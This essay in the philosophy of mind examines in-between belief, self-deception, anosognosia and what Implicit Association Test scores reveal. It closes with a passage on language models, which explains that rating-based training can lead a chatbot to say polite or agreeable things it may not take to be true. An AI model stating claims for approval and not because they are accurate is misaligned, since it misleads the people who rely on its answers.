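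We could use "belief" for what Daniel endorses or for how he generally lives and reacts. Schwitzgebel thinks that such a central word should describe what matters most, which is how people live, and that we can use "judgement" for what they endorse. He thinks this choice would express better values, keep philosophers from focusing too narrowly on the intellect, and make it harder for people to be complacent. To find out whether he believed in equal respect, Daniel would have to look at how he treats waiters, not just ask himself whether he agrees with the idea.

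Gendler, Zimmerman and Karen Jones have worried that this is too harsh. Daniel may become defensive if we question whether he believes what he says. He might listen more readily to someone who agreed that he believes it and then pointed out how he behaves. Schwitzgebel replies that research on confronting people about prejudice does not clearly support the gentler approach, and that calling Daniel's attitude mixed is less harsh than denying that he has the belief.

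Another worry is that the proposal could make people more complacent. If Daniel fully believes in equal respect, his conduct contradicts his beliefs, and he has a reason to change it. If he only half believes in it, his conduct fits his beliefs fairly well. Schwitzgebel doubts that many people would use this as an excuse. He adds that people sometimes act more wisely than they speak, as with a mother who says that her struggling son will soon be a top salesman but mostly acts as if he won't. That is true, but it does not help with Daniel. Only a study of people like him could show whether they behave better when described as fully believing or as half believing.

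Representationalists can also deny that much is left for us to choose. If Juliet has two stored representations that guide different parts of her life, that is a fact for psychologists to discover, whatever we call them. The practical argument would then settle only which of the two we should call a "belief".

### What more we would need to know about Juliet

Suppose that another university marks Juliet's students' exams anonymously, and that she bets her own money on how each student will do before the results come out. The bets would reward accurate expectations, and the anonymous marking would leave no room for favouritism.

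If the teacher bets on equal results for black and white students, and marks fairly whenever she has time to think, then she probably believes what she says. Her other reactions would be brief and limited, like trembling on a glass floor. If she bets against her black students every year, and her talk of equality never requires her to give anything up or changes what she does, Hunter's verdict is more plausible. It would be more plausible still if blatant racism did not shock her.

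A shift in belief would be the best explanation if her bets depended on when she made them. She might bet on equal results in July, when the campus is empty, and against her black students in September, just after meeting them. Her confidence in equality as a general claim should also drop then, so she would hedge if she had to write an article about it that evening.

To show that she has two separately stored beliefs, we would want to find that some evidence changes one without changing the other. A new study might lead her to revise her lectures but not her bets on individual students, and meeting a brilliant black student might do the reverse. She should also draw further conclusions from each belief. If the racist one only made her uneasy, we would have less reason to call it a belief.

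If she were acting on a preference instead, she would bet on equal results, name by name, and still invite only white students to her meetings. She might also overmark students she likes, whatever their race, which would suggest that her feelings often influence her assessments.

The in-between verdict would be most natural if none of these patterns appeared. For example, she might bet fairly on exams but not on essays, and hire fairly but mark unfairly, with no trigger, preference or separate store of beliefs to explain the difference. We could then predict her behavior only by learning her habits one at a time.

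## Can someone sincerely deny what another part of the mind registers?

The mother who denies that her son smokes marijuana has a motive that Ben lacks, because she would be miserable if she believed it. Some psychologists and philosophers would say that part of her mind has registered the truth, and that her wish not to know it keeps it out of consciousness. Others, including Mele in *Real self-deception* (1997), think that a wish like hers can bias how she treats the evidence, so that she never comes to believe that her son smokes marijuana.

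### Repression

Sigmund Freud used the word *repression* for shutting something out of consciousness and keeping it out. He thought people mainly repress wishes and impulses, and the thoughts and memories connected with them, when being aware of them would be too painful or shameful. In a 1909 lecture he compared a repressed wish to a heckler whom the audience throws out of the hall. A few people then have to put their chairs against the door, and the heckler can still bang on it. Freud thought repression also takes continual effort, and that what a person has repressed goes on affecting her through dreams, slips of the tongue and physical symptoms.

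One of Freud's early patients, whom he called Elisabeth von R., had pains in her legs that her doctors could not explain. Freud concluded that she was in love with her sister's husband and could not bear to know it. In the case history he published in 1895, she recalls standing at her dead sister's bedside and thinking that the husband was now free to marry her. Freud believed that she had repressed this thought at once and developed the pains in its place. When he told her she had been in love with her brother-in-law, she protested that it wasn't true and complained of terrible pain. He regarded this as *resistance*, an unwitting effort to keep the repressed thought out of consciousness. Many years later she told her daughter that Freud had tried to persuade her she loved her brother-in-law, but that this wasn't really true.

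Even if Freud was right, she hid a love from herself, not a belief. A woman who loves a man and believes that she doesn't is wrong about herself, but she has contradictory beliefs only if she also believes, unconsciously, that she loves him.

The dispute over recovered memories is a separate matter, because it concerns whether people can lose and regain the memory of an event, and the mother remembers her son's red eyes perfectly well. In the 1980s and 1990s many adults, often in therapy, came to remember childhood abuse that they had not recalled before. Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell found in 1995 that about a quarter of 24 volunteers came to remember, at least in part, an invented episode of getting lost in a shopping mall. A larger study in 2023 put the figure at 35%, though critics who re-examined its data argued that many of these people remembered very little of the supposed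 event. Most researchers now accept that people can go for years without thinking of real abuse and then remember it, and that suggestion can produce false memories. They still disagree about whether a special mechanism ever blocks memories of real abuse, or whether ordinary forgetting and avoidance are enough to explain the gap. A recovered memory can be vivid and confidently held but false, so it needs independent corroboration.

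### A belief that makes sense of conduct

In a 1915 essay, Freud argued for the unconscious mainly on the grounds that our conscious thoughts leave gaps. People forget appointments they meant to keep, or reach conclusions without knowing how. Much of this makes sense if they also have unconscious thoughts. Freud added that we know other people's minds only by inferring them from what they say and do, and that we should interpret our own unexplained acts in the same way.

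The patient who took back her brother's key is a good candidate for such an explanation. Her conscious beliefs give her no reason to reread the solicitor's letters or keep her brother away at Christmas. But all of this would be reasonable if she believed that he had betrayed her, so one hidden belief would explain several puzzling actions. By contrast, a headache might explain why she lost her temper with her husband, but it would not give her a reason to do so.

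Explanations of this kind risk fitting any conduct. Karl Popper gave the example of two men, one who pushes a child into the water to drown it and one who gives his life trying to save it. A Freudian could explain the first man by repression and the second by sublimation, the redirection of a forbidden impulse into something admirable. Similarly, if the patient had invited her brother to dinner every week, the analyst could have said that she was overcompensating for her belief that he had betrayed her. Freud could even treat a denial as support for an interpretation. When a patient said that a woman in a dream was not his mother, Freud concluded that she was. He later conceded that neither a patient's yes nor a no settles whether an interpretation is correct, and gave more weight to what the patient went on to say or remember.

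Augusto aptly compares conduct to a curve drawn without axes, which could represent any number of functions until someone supplies the context. But he also assumes that a belief lies behind every action, except perhaps for reflexes. Anyone who assumes this can ask only which belief the patient has, and cannot discover that she was merely grieving or anxious.

Adolf Grünbaum replied to Popper that some of Freud's claims were testable. For example, Freud traced paranoia to repressed homosexual desire, so paranoia should become rarer as societies become more tolerant of homosexuality. An analyst could make a claim about a single patient testable by writing down in advance what would count against it. Suppose the patient's brother offers to invest her savings and to drive her to a hospital appointment. If she believes that he cheated her over the estate, she should refuse the first offer but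 might well accept the second. If she simply resents him as their father's favourite, she has as much reason to refuse one as the other. It would help if her husband kept the record, since he doesn't know what the analyst expects.

### Deceiving oneself

When one person lies to another, the liar believes one thing and deliberately gets the other person to believe the opposite. If self-deception works the same way, it raises two puzzles. A mother who deceives herself about her son's smoking would have to believe both that he smokes and that he doesn't. She would also have to carry out a plan to fool herself without seeing through it.

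Donald Davidson accepted that self-deceivers are in something like this position and explained it by dividing the mind. In his example, Carlos has failed his driving test twice, and his instructor is not encouraging. Carlos can see that he will probably fail again. This thought is painful, so he dwells on his charm and his acquaintance with the examiner until he believes that he will pass. Davidson held that Carlos must still recognise where the evidence points, because that recognition keeps him looking for comfort. In Davidson's view, a boundary in Carlos's mind separates his belief that he will pass from the rule that one should believe what one's total evidence supports.

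Davidson posited such boundaries because he thought that, in irrational thinking, one mental state causes another without being a reason for it. This often happens between two people. For example, a woman who wants her neighbour to visit her garden grows a beautiful flower there, and he comes to see it. Her wish caused him to want to come in, but it was not his reason for wanting to. Davidson thought that something similar could happen within one person only if her mind had partly independent parts.

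David Pears went further and suggested that one part of the mind can act almost like an agent, manipulating the rest for its own aims. This would explain why self-deceivers can seem so cunning. But Jean-Paul Sartre had already objected to Freud that whatever keeps a thought out of consciousness has to recognise the thought to do so. If part of the mother knows about the marijuana and manages what the rest of her thinks, then one agent is deceiving another, and she is no longer deceiving herself. Romdenh-Romluc doubts that a second centre of consciousness could account for unconscious beliefs in general. A footballer who passes the ball through a gap relies on many beliefs that he has no time to consider, and a second consciousness would have no time to consider them either.

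Mele rejects the comparison between self-deception and lying. On his account, someone deceives herself into a belief if the belief is false, her desires bias how she treats the relevant evidence, this bias causes the belief in a normal way, and her evidence supports the opposite better. He claims that these conditions are jointly sufficient, not that they are necessary. None of them requires her to have ever believed the truth or intended to deceive herself.

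One of his examples is Sid, who is fond of his classmate Roz. When she refuses to go out with him and reminds him that she has a boyfriend, he concludes that she is playing hard to get. Ziva Kunda found evidence of such bias in a 1987 experiment, in which 75 women and 86 men read an article linking caffeine to a breast disease in women. Women who drank a lot of caffeine were less convinced of the link than women who drank little, while men who drank a lot were, if anything, slightly more convinced than men who drank little. When the article described a less serious danger, the difference between the two groups of women disappeared. The women who drank a lot of caffeine may just have looked harder for flaws in the article, rather than first finding it convincing and then talking themselves out of it.

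A husband who insists his wife is faithful may still treat her with distrust. Mele replies that the husband can believe she is faithful while thinking there is a real chance he is wrong. The same could be true of the mother and her suspicions.

William Talbott, in a commentary on Mele's article, finds it hard to believe that blind bias could make some self-deceivers so resourceful in avoiding the conclusion that their belief is wishful. He has also argued that bias cannot explain why people deceive themselves on some occasions and not on others. A scholar may want his paper to be ready to submit as much as he later wants its rejection to be unfair, yet deceive himself only about the rejection. Mele answers that the consequences of a mistake can make the difference. The scholar would suffer for submitting a bad paper, but he loses little by blaming the referees. This answers the objection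 about selectivity better than the one about resourcefulness. Other commentators, Dennis Krebs, J'Anne Ward and Tim Racine, point out that bias may be able to explain these cases without being their actual cause.

Robert Audi holds instead that the self-deceived person unconsciously knows the truth and sincerely asserts the falsehood without believing it. On this view, the mother believes only that her son smokes. *Self-Deception*, a 2024 study of the ordinary concept, tested whether people side with Audi or with Mele. Its results did not fit any definition that gives necessary and sufficient conditions, so ordinary usage is unlikely to settle the question.

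### Failing to recognise one's own voice

Gur and Sackeim (1979), in *Self-deception*, tried to show that people hold contradictory beliefs. Their four criteria were that a person must have two contradictory beliefs, have them at the same time, be unaware of one of them, and be unaware of it because of a motive. In their first experiment, 60 undergraduates listened to recordings of voices and said whether each was their own. Some failed to recognise themselves, but their skin conductance, which rises with slight sweating, responded as it usually does when people hear their own voice. Other measures indicated that they did not know they had made a mistake.

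A second experiment, with another 60 undergraduates, tested whether the mistakes had a motive. The researchers first made each student succeed or fail at something, on the theory that people who have just failed would rather avoid confronting themselves. The students who failed were more likely to miss their own voices, and those who succeeded were more likely to make mistakes about other people's.

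The argument's weak point is the step from a skin response to a belief. Mele suggests that the body may react to a familiar voice at a lower threshold than the mind needs to form any belief, conscious or unconscious, about whose voice it is. Gibbins and Douglas (1985), in *Voice recognition and self-deception*, report almost the same results with voices that were not the listener's own. The skin response may therefore show only that a voice is familiar, which does not contradict "that isn't me". Augusto mentions that people with prosopagnosia, who cannot consciously recognise faces, can show skin responses to faces they know. They have no motive for failing to recognise their families, so such responses can occur without self-deception.

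Gur and Sackeim replied that if bodily responses cannot count as evidence of belief, nobody could test for a belief that its holder cannot report. They also pointed out that researchers have used such responses for decades to detect lies. Mele accepts that bodily responses can in principle be evidence of belief, and objects only to what Gur and Sackeim infer from the ones they measured.

*Your body exhibits subtle physiological changes when you engage in self-deception* (Dolan 2026) describes a University of Turin study in which 32 volunteers had to persuade a supposed expert that they had done well on a set of puzzles. Their skin conductance was highest when they knew they had done badly, lowest when they knew they had done well, and in between when they had been left unsure. The researchers regard the middle result as a sign of self-deception. But the volunteers made the claim because they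 were told to, so it was not a sincere assertion, and being unsure might itself be mildly stressful.

The case for unconscious belief would be more convincing if the unacknowledged recognition affected what people went on to conclude. Suppose a student denies that a voice is hers and then learns that its owner has to give a speech in ten minutes. If she started to prepare one, we would have much better evidence that she believed the voice was hers.

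### Holding one's arm in cold water

In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) looked for self-deception in people's behaviour. They asked 38 undergraduates to keep a forearm in circulating cold water for as long as they could bear it, then to repeat the task after exercising. Between the two attempts, they told some students that people with healthy hearts and long lives tolerate the cold better after exercise, and told others that such people tolerate it worse. Changing how long they kept an arm in the water could not improve the students' hearts, so all they could gain by it was a better-looking result.

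Their tolerance nevertheless tended to change in the favourable direction, and most of them denied having tried to change it. A popular account, Exploring Your Mind's *Quattrone and Tversky's Experiment on Self-Deception* (2020), reports that 29 of the 38 denied it and that 60% of these concluded that they had healthy hearts. The Stanford University News Service reports that the few who admitted trying had less confidence in the diagnosis. This makes sense, since a result you know you produced on purpose is no evidence about your heart.

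Quattrone and Tversky concluded that many of the students who denied trying also believed, without being aware of it, that they had tried. Mele sees no need to attribute this unconscious belief to them. He thinks we can explain what they did just by saying that they wanted healthy hearts and thought a change in tolerance would be a sign of a healthy heart. Ariela Lazar objects that nobody can do something for a reason without recognising, at some level, that she is doing it. That seems too strong. A man who wants to keep talking to a friend may slow down to match her pace without having any belief about how fast he is walking.

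The students may even have been telling the truth. The psychologist Irving Kirsch notes, in discussing hypnosis, that people's beliefs about how they feel can change how they feel, as placebos show. If the water hurt less when a student hoped it would, he could have left his arm in longer without trying to.

*Effort denial in self-deception* (Fernbach, Hagmayer and Sloman 2014) reports a similar result with women who thought that their pain tolerance would indicate how good their skin would be in future. Their tolerance shifted toward whichever level indicated better skin, while their reports of how hard they had tried shifted in the opposite direction. A placebo effect on the pain itself might explain this result too, but it cannot explain why the same pattern appeared when people searched for hidden pictures in a task that supposedly measured self-control.

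Fernbach and colleagues think that people in these experiments divide their confidence between two explanations of what they did, either that they chose to do it or that it just happened, and then favour whichever is more flattering. In *Self-deception requires vagueness*, Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer had people track dots on a screen after telling them that speed was a sign of high or low intelligence. People adjusted their speed in the direction that suggested high intelligence only when the feedback was vague. That fits the idea of divided confidence well, because exact figures leave less room for a flattering explanation. If people had held a hidden belief all along that they were cheating, it is less clear why exact figures should have stopped them.

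### Denying that one is paralysed

After a stroke, usually in the right half of the brain, some patients cannot move their left arm but insist that they can. Neurologists call this *anosognosia*. When asked to raise the arm, a patient may say that she has done so or that she is too tired. Her denial is often sincere, and she has far more evidence against it than the mother has about her son.

Gianna Cocchini and colleagues (2010) compared what such patients said with how they approached tasks that people normally do with two hands. For instance, someone who can use both hands holds a tray at its two ends, while someone who knows that one arm is useless supports it in the middle. Some patients who denied their paralysis handled objects as one-handed people do. This is better evidence of a belief than a skin response is, because the information affects how a patient carries out a plan. But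 these patients might only have acquired a new motor habit after dropping a few things. V. S. Ramachandran had earlier offered a few patients a choice between a one-handed task and a two-handed task with a bigger prize. They nearly always chose the two-handed task, even after failing at it.

Aikaterini Fotopoulou and colleagues (2010) tested fourteen patients paralysed after right-sided strokes, seven of whom denied being paralysed. The patients heard sentences with the last word missing and had to complete them with a word that did not fit. To take an invented example, after "She brushed her teeth and went to" they could say anything except "bed". Compared with the patients who knew they were paralysed, those who denied it were slowed more by sentences about disability than by other upsetting sentences. Yet they said the sentences about disability had nothing to do with them.

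The study had only seven patients in each group, so the result needs repeating on a larger scale. It also does not show what the patients believed. Their doctors and families had presumably told them many times that they were paralysed, and people can become sensitive about a subject even when they do not accept what others say about it. A man whose colleagues had falsely accused him of theft might also be slow to complete sentences about stealing.

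In a 2004 study, Anthony Marcel and colleagues asked patients how well they could do various two-handed tasks, and then how well the examiner could do them if he were in the patient's condition. Some patients rated themselves highly but said the examiner would do badly. To answer the second question, they had to use information about their own condition that they had not used to answer the first.

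Other evidence suggests that the denial affects more than what patients say. When healthy people draw lines with one hand and circles with the other, the lines start to curve. Francesca Garbarini and colleagues (2012) asked patients with a paralysed left arm to draw lines with the right hand while trying to draw circles with the left. The lines stayed fairly straight if the patients knew about the paralysis, but curved if they denied it. The brains of those who denied it were apparently still planning left-arm movements as if the arm worked, which would help explain why they felt that it had moved.

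It is also doubtful that these patients have a motive for their denial. Most people would find paralysis of the right arm at least as distressing as paralysis of the left, but patients deny it less often. Cold water in the left ear, which stimulates the organs of balance, can make a patient briefly admit her paralysis, though she has no less reason to fear it. During such an interval, one of Ramachandran's patients said that her arm had been paralysed for several days. She may have registered this while she was denying it, or worked it out on the spot from being in hospital. Fotopoulou and colleagues (2009) described another patient, who permanently stopped denying her paralysis as soon as she saw herself on video. If she had been protecting herself from the truth, it is hard to explain why seeing her arm from the outside was enough to end her denial.

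## What do indirect tests of attitudes measure?

Social psychologists study attitudes, especially towards race, by timing people's answers, much as researchers timed how stroke patients completed sentences about disability. They call such tests *indirect measures* because participants don't report their attitudes. A short computer test could reveal what Juliet believes about her black students if these tests detect beliefs, but if they detect only associations, she could get a high score without believing anything she would deny.

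### How the Implicit Association Test works

Anthony Greenwald and two colleagues introduced the most widely used indirect measure, the Implicit Association Test or IAT, in 1998. In their first experiment, people sorted flowers, insects, and pleasant and unpleasant words. In the race version, white and black faces replace the flowers and insects. The person sees one face or word at a time and presses a left or right key to sort it. Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021), in *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*, describe a standard test of 190 trials in seven blocks, which for race could run like this:

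| Block | Trials | Left key | Right key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Black faces | White faces |
| 2 | 20 | Unpleasant words | Pleasant words |
| 3 and 4 | 20, then 40 | Black faces or unpleasant words | White faces or pleasant words |
| 5 | 30 | White faces | Black faces |
| 6 and 7 | 20, then 40 | White faces or unpleasant words | Black faces or pleasant words |

Only the blocks that combine faces with words count towards the score. Suppose Juliet takes 660 milliseconds on average in blocks 3 and 4, and 780 in blocks 6 and 7, where black faces share a key with pleasant words. The difference is 120 milliseconds. If the standard deviation of all her times in these four blocks is 240, her score is 120 divided by 240, or 0.5. By convention, that is a moderate preference for white faces. Dividing by the standard deviation makes it fairer to compare her with people whose times vary much more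 or less than hers. (The full procedure calculates one score from the shorter blocks and another from the longer ones, then averages them.)

The score is only a comparison, so it cannot show whether Juliet responds warmly to white faces or coldly to black ones. Researchers also disagree about whether a score of zero means someone has no preference. Hart Blanton and colleagues argued in 2015 that the neutral point is higher, so the usual scoring overstates by about 30% the number of people who prefer white faces. Greenwald and colleagues defend zero as the neutral point, citing an analysis of 36 studies.

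People also sort some things slowly for reasons unrelated to their attitudes. An unfamiliar category can seem to have negative associations just because its members are hard to classify. The choice of examples also affects the results, which changed when two researchers used nettles and poison ivy as examples of flowers and included butterflies among the insects.

### What one score shows about one person

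If Juliet took the test again next month, she might score quite differently. Across 58 studies, the correlation between people's scores on two occasions averaged .50. If the average score in her group is 0.3 and she scores 0.5, the best guess for her next score is therefore 0.4. Greenwald and colleagues conclude that one cannot diagnose an individual's attitude from a single IAT. Averaging repeated scores is more reliable, as it is with blood pressure readings, and the average of eight scores collected over two years had a reliability of .89.

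IAT scores have also only weakly predicted how people treat others. In *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues (2013) combined studies of race and ethnicity and found an average correlation of about .15 between IAT scores and measures of discrimination. With a correlation that low, about 55 of every 100 people with above-average scores would also discriminate more than average, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. Oswald and colleagues concluded that the IAT predicted discrimination no better than asking people about their attitudes. An earlier analysis by Greenwald and others had found a correlation of about .24 for racial attitudes, but it included only relationships the researchers had reason to expect.

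The test's unreliability explains part of this weakness. Greenwald and Lai (2019) point out in *Implicit Social Cognition* that retest reliability limits how well a single measure can correlate with anything else. But a test with a reliability of .50 could still correlate at about .71 with perfectly measured behaviour, so unreliability alone cannot account for a correlation of .15.

Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues (2018), in *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior*, assembled a much larger set of 217 research reports covering 36,071 people. They estimated that the correlation between IAT scores and behaviour in a typical study could lie between −.14 and .32. The correlation depended heavily on whether the study measured behaviour that matched the test. A race IAT compares two groups, so it should predict the difference between someone's donations to a black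 student group and a white one better than her donations to either group alone. The average correlation was .37 for 13 results from studies that matched behaviour to the test well and met other standards of design, and .02 for six results from studies that scored low on these features. Both averages are based on few results, and most of the studies had too few participants.

In the same analysis, Kurdi and colleagues did not find that the score predicted behaviour people don't control, such as how far away they sit from someone, better than it predicted their considered decisions. This is a problem for the view that the score measures a purely automatic reaction, since such a reaction should predict uncontrolled behaviour better.

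### Can people predict their own scores?

Greenwald and Lai use "implicit" to mean only "indirectly measured", though many people take it to mean "unconscious". In 2014, Adam Hahn and colleagues tested whether people are aware of the attitudes behind their scores on indirect tests. They explained the IAT to students, showed them pictures from five tests about pairs of social groups, and asked them to predict their results. The predictions were surprisingly accurate, even though the students' scores did not correspond closely to the attitudes they reported.

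Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn (2024), in *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited*, combined 17 exact replications. The average correlation between a person's predictions and her own scores was .56 after correction, and was higher in laboratories (.61) than online (.37). These correlations measure how well a person predicted the pattern of her own scores across five tests. Juliet might correctly predict that she would show a stronger preference when comparing black and white faces than when comparing children and adults, without knowing whether her preference was strong compared with other people's.

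People can also predict their scores on tests about other topics. *Awareness and Calibration* reports similar accuracy for baked goods. In *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes*, Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn (2022) found that people's own predictions matched their scores on tests of gender stereotypes better than a random other person's predictions did. Adam Morris and Benedek Kurdi (2023) tested a much wider range of topics and found that people predicted their own scores far better than observers could.

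One explanation is that people notice their reactions directly. Another, which the philosopher Jules Holroyd favours, is that they infer their attitudes from their behaviour, much as the patient and her analyst did. *A Patchier Picture Still* objects that people cannot observe their behaviour on a test they have not yet taken. But people often predict what they will do from what they have done before. Juliet could predict her score by remembering how often she has crossed the road to avoid a black stranger, or by assuming that it will match the feelings she already acknowledges.

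To remove these clues, Kurdi, Melnikoff and Morris (2026), in *Unconscious mental content in implicit evaluation*, ran eight experiments in which 6,794 people learned about unfamiliar things in ways that pushed their stated evaluations and their indirect scores in opposite directions. Participants could then predict their indirect scores poorly or not at all, and often got the direction of the change wrong. In an earlier version of the paper, *Awareness of implicit evaluations reexamined*, the standardised relation between predictions and scores was 0.35 when people's stated and implicit evaluations agreed and 0.06 when they conflicted. Nudler, Morris and Kurdi, in *The Explicit Anchor*, found the same problem in three further experiments with made-up words. When the two evaluations conflicted, people predicted their scores less accurately than chance.

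These experiments make it likely that people often work out their scores from what they already know about themselves, but don't rule out that some people can notice a reaction directly. The learning changed implicit evaluations much less than stated ones, so participants may have had only a faint reaction to notice. A lifetime of experience with real groups could produce stronger reactions.

Some of the gap between what people say and how they score also comes from their reluctance to report attitudes they may be well aware of. *Biased by our imaginings*, a philosophical paper on implicit bias, describes a study by Jason Nier in which people's answers to a questionnaire about race were related to their IAT scores when they believed researchers could detect their true attitudes.

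A person could perfectly predict her result on an indirect test without assenting to a prejudiced belief. Juliet might say, "I expect to be slower when black faces go with pleasant words," and still sincerely deny that black people are any worse than white people.

### Associations or beliefs?

People associate two things when one brings the other to mind. Salt makes many people think of pepper, but in making that association they don't take anything to be true about salt.

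Gendler's notion of alief suggests that IAT scores reflect associations. If so, people should acquire implicit attitudes by repeatedly encountering two things together, and lose them by encountering each with other things. Arguments should make little difference, and so should adding the word "not", just as people remained wary of a bottle of sugar labeled "not poison".

An influential experiment seemed to show people forming such associations without noticing, but the result did not replicate. Rydell and colleagues (2006), in *Of Two Minds*, described a person's good behaviour to participants while flashing negative words too briefly for them to see. Participants said they liked the person, but their IAT scores were negative. Aust, Heycke and colleagues, in *Of Two Minds: A registered replication*, repeated the experiment with 593 people in four countries and found overwhelming evidence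 against any such difference between what participants said and their IAT scores.

Mandelbaum argued in 2016 that implicit attitudes are more like beliefs, because people use them as premises for inference. Part of the evidence came from an experiment by Bertram Gawronski, Eva Walther and Hartmut Blank (2005). Participants formed good or bad opinions of several people, then learned whom those people liked and disliked. Someone disliked by a nasty person is associated with both that person and dislike, so he should be rated lowest if associations simply add up. Yet on an indirect measure, participants rated him more favourably than someone the nasty person liked, as if they had reasoned that their enemy's enemy was their friend.

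Levy objects that implicit attitudes enter into too few inferences. Aiden Gregg, Beate Seibt and Mahzarin Banaji (2006) found support for this. They described one imaginary group as good and another as bad, and participants quickly developed a matching implicit preference. When the researchers then said they had mixed up the groups, participants reversed their stated opinions, but their implicit preference hardly changed.

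Mandelbaum proposes a theory of belief formation in *Thinking is Believing* (2013) that could explain why the preference was easier to create than to undo. On this theory, people automatically believe any proposition they entertain. Rejecting it afterwards takes effort and is harder when they are busy with something else. But this makes beliefs very easy to acquire. A woman who reads a racist slogan on a wall would believe it until she managed to reject it. If the belief behind Juliet's score is of this kind, it may not distinguish her from anyone else who has heard the stereotype.

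Experiments can separate associations from beliefs by pairing two things while varying how they are related. Suppose people learn that one new drug causes headaches and another cures them. Both drugs are paired with headaches, so association alone should make people dislike both, but anyone who understands what each drug does should prefer the cure. Kurdi, Kirsten Morehouse and Yarrow Dunham (2023) reviewed such experiments. The relation usually affected responses more than the pairing did, even on implicit measures, but its effect was much smaller on those measures than on people's stated evaluations and varied considerably between experiments.

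Another good test is whether a new fact changes the meaning of old ones. Thomas Mann and Melissa Ferguson (2015) told participants about a man who broke into his neighbours' houses and took precious things. Participants formed a negative implicit evaluation of him, which became positive when they learned that the houses were on fire and the precious things were children. It is hard to see how one more association could do this unless people also used the new fact to reinterpret the break-ins.

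Together, these experiments count against the view that implicit attitudes are only associations. But they mostly tested attitudes to people and groups that participants had only just heard of. Attitudes to real groups seem harder to change permanently. Calvin Lai and colleagues (2016) tested nine ways of reducing implicit racial preferences. All nine worked at first, but none of the reductions lasted more than a few days. If the participants had revised a belief in response to evidence, we would expect the revision to last longer, unless they soon forgot the evidence.

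*Biased by our imaginings* suggests a third possibility, that implicit biases are unconscious imaginings. When someone imagines that a stranger is dangerous, what she imagines could be true or false, and imagining it might affect how she reacts to him, but she need not believe it. One could test this by giving the same description of a group to some people as fact and to others as fiction. If both versions had equally large and lasting effects on scores on indirect tests, we would have less reason to call the resulting states beliefs.

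### Tests of particular propositions

Even if the IAT detects a belief, it often doesn't show which one. A person might link black faces with unpleasant words because she thinks black people are bad, or because she thinks other people treat them badly. Eric Uhlmann and colleagues reported in 2006 that linking a group with oppression made implicit evaluations of it more negative. But Kurdi, Amy Krosch and Melissa Ferguson (2023) found in seven demonstrations that people implicitly evaluated oppressed groups more positively.

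The content is clearer when a test uses whole sentences. Giuseppe Sartori and colleagues (2008) designed a version of the IAT in which people sort statements about their own past and statements that are plainly true or false. A man who spent last Christmas in Paris should be faster when "I spent Christmas in Paris" shares a response key with true statements.

Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcárcel (2012) used the speed of people's answers to study scientific beliefs. They asked 150 undergraduates to judge, as quickly as possible, whether statements from ten areas of science were true. Some statements were true according to both science and the intuitive ideas children form before they study it, such as "The moon revolves around the Earth". Others had similar wording but were true only according to science, such as "The Earth revolves around the sun". The students were slower and less accurate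 when science and early intuition disagreed. Shtulman and Valcárcel concluded that learning science suppresses the earlier ideas without replacing them. These ideas may persist even in experts, since Robert Goldberg and Sharon Thompson-Schill (2009) found that biology professors were slower to classify plants than animals as living things.

Because the statements were worded similarly, it is less likely that the students just took longer to read one kind. But the delay shows only that something interfered with giving the right answer. The sun still looks as if it moves across the sky, and a student could need a moment to set that appearance aside without believing that the sun circles the Earth.

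A student might hesitate before saying that coats do not produce heat. If she also believed that they do, she should expect ice cream to melt faster in a coat than on the table. If she wraps it in a coat to keep it cold, her hesitation probably came from an old idea that no longer guides her.

Young children can show a similar conflict between their gaze and their answers. Wendy Clements and Josef Perner (1994) told children a story about a mouse called Sam, who put his cheese in one place and went to sleep. While he slept, another mouse moved it. When Sam woke up and wanted his cheese, the experimenter wondered aloud where he would look for it and recorded where the children looked. From just under the age of three, most looked at the place where Sam had left the cheese. Yet when the experimenter asked directly where Sam would go, many of these children pointed to where the cheese really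 was.

Those children were apparently not just hedging. Ted Ruffman and colleagues (2001) let children bet counters on where a character in a similar story would go, and children who had looked at the right place still bet confidently on the wrong one. The correct expectation affected neither their bets nor their answers, but Wendy Garnham and Perner (2001) found that it could affect quick actions. When children had to move a mat to catch a character coming down one of two slides, those who moved it without hesitating often chose the right slide, even if they gave the wrong answer when asked.

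Louisa Kulke and colleagues (2018) tried to replicate four well-known related tests, which infer an understanding of false beliefs from where people look first. Only one gave the expected result, and it no longer did once the researchers ruled out other possible explanations. People's results on the different tests were also unrelated. These findings show that it is risky to base a claim about what someone expects on a single measure of where they look, although none of the tests used the mouse story.

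### When does a response show a belief?

Before we use an indirect test to ascribe a belief to someone, we should be able to say what that person believes. Juliet could take one IAT with words such as "clever" and "stupid", and another with words such as "sunshine" and "vomit". If she were equally slow to pair black faces with "clever" and with "sunshine", the tests would suggest a general unease. If she were slow only with "clever", the delay would fit a belief about intelligence better, though it could still reflect a mere association with that word.

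We also need to know whether Juliet uses this content in reasoning, since even representationalists require that of a belief. Suppose she learns that success at an unfamiliar puzzle depends entirely on intelligence. If she believed that her black students were less intelligent, she should expect them to do worse at it, even though she has no associations with the puzzle. If she expects no difference, she is not using any such belief here.

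A belief should also respond to evidence, and a good argument should change it more than a bad one that uses the same favourable words. This requirement cannot be too strict, because people also resist evidence against beliefs they openly acknowledge. But if Juliet's scores changed whenever she saw pleasant photographs of black people and never changed when she learned how well her black students had done, we would have little reason to think that the scores reflected what she believed about their ability.

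Finally, the same attitude should affect her in different situations. A reaction that appears only when she sorts faces at speed could be a habit of sorting. If it also led her to expect less of a black job applicant and to be surprised by a black student's clever remark, attributing a belief to her would explain more than listing her reactions separately. Because IAT scores correlate only weakly with behaviour on average, we cannot infer these other effects from a score of 0.5. We would have to look for them in how she treats her students and applicants.

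## What can a language model's behaviour show about what it believes?

Researchers can test a language model far more thoroughly than they can test Juliet. They can ask it a question thousands of times, starting a new conversation each time, and can change a single word. But the way developers train these systems makes it less clear what the answers show.

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each *token*, a word or piece of a word, that might come next. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein 2024) gives the example of "New Orleans is in", after which a good model makes "Louisiana" likely and "banana" unlikely. In the first phase of training, developers feed the network a huge amount of text, and after each passage they slightly adjust its *weights*, the numbers that determine how it processes input, to make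 the token that actually came next more probable. In the second phase, people or other AI models rate its answers, and developers adjust the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. Raters tend to like true answers, but they may also like polite, agreeable and cautious ones. If a chatbot says that women manage people as well as men do, it may take the claim to be true, or it may say so only because training rewarded that answer.

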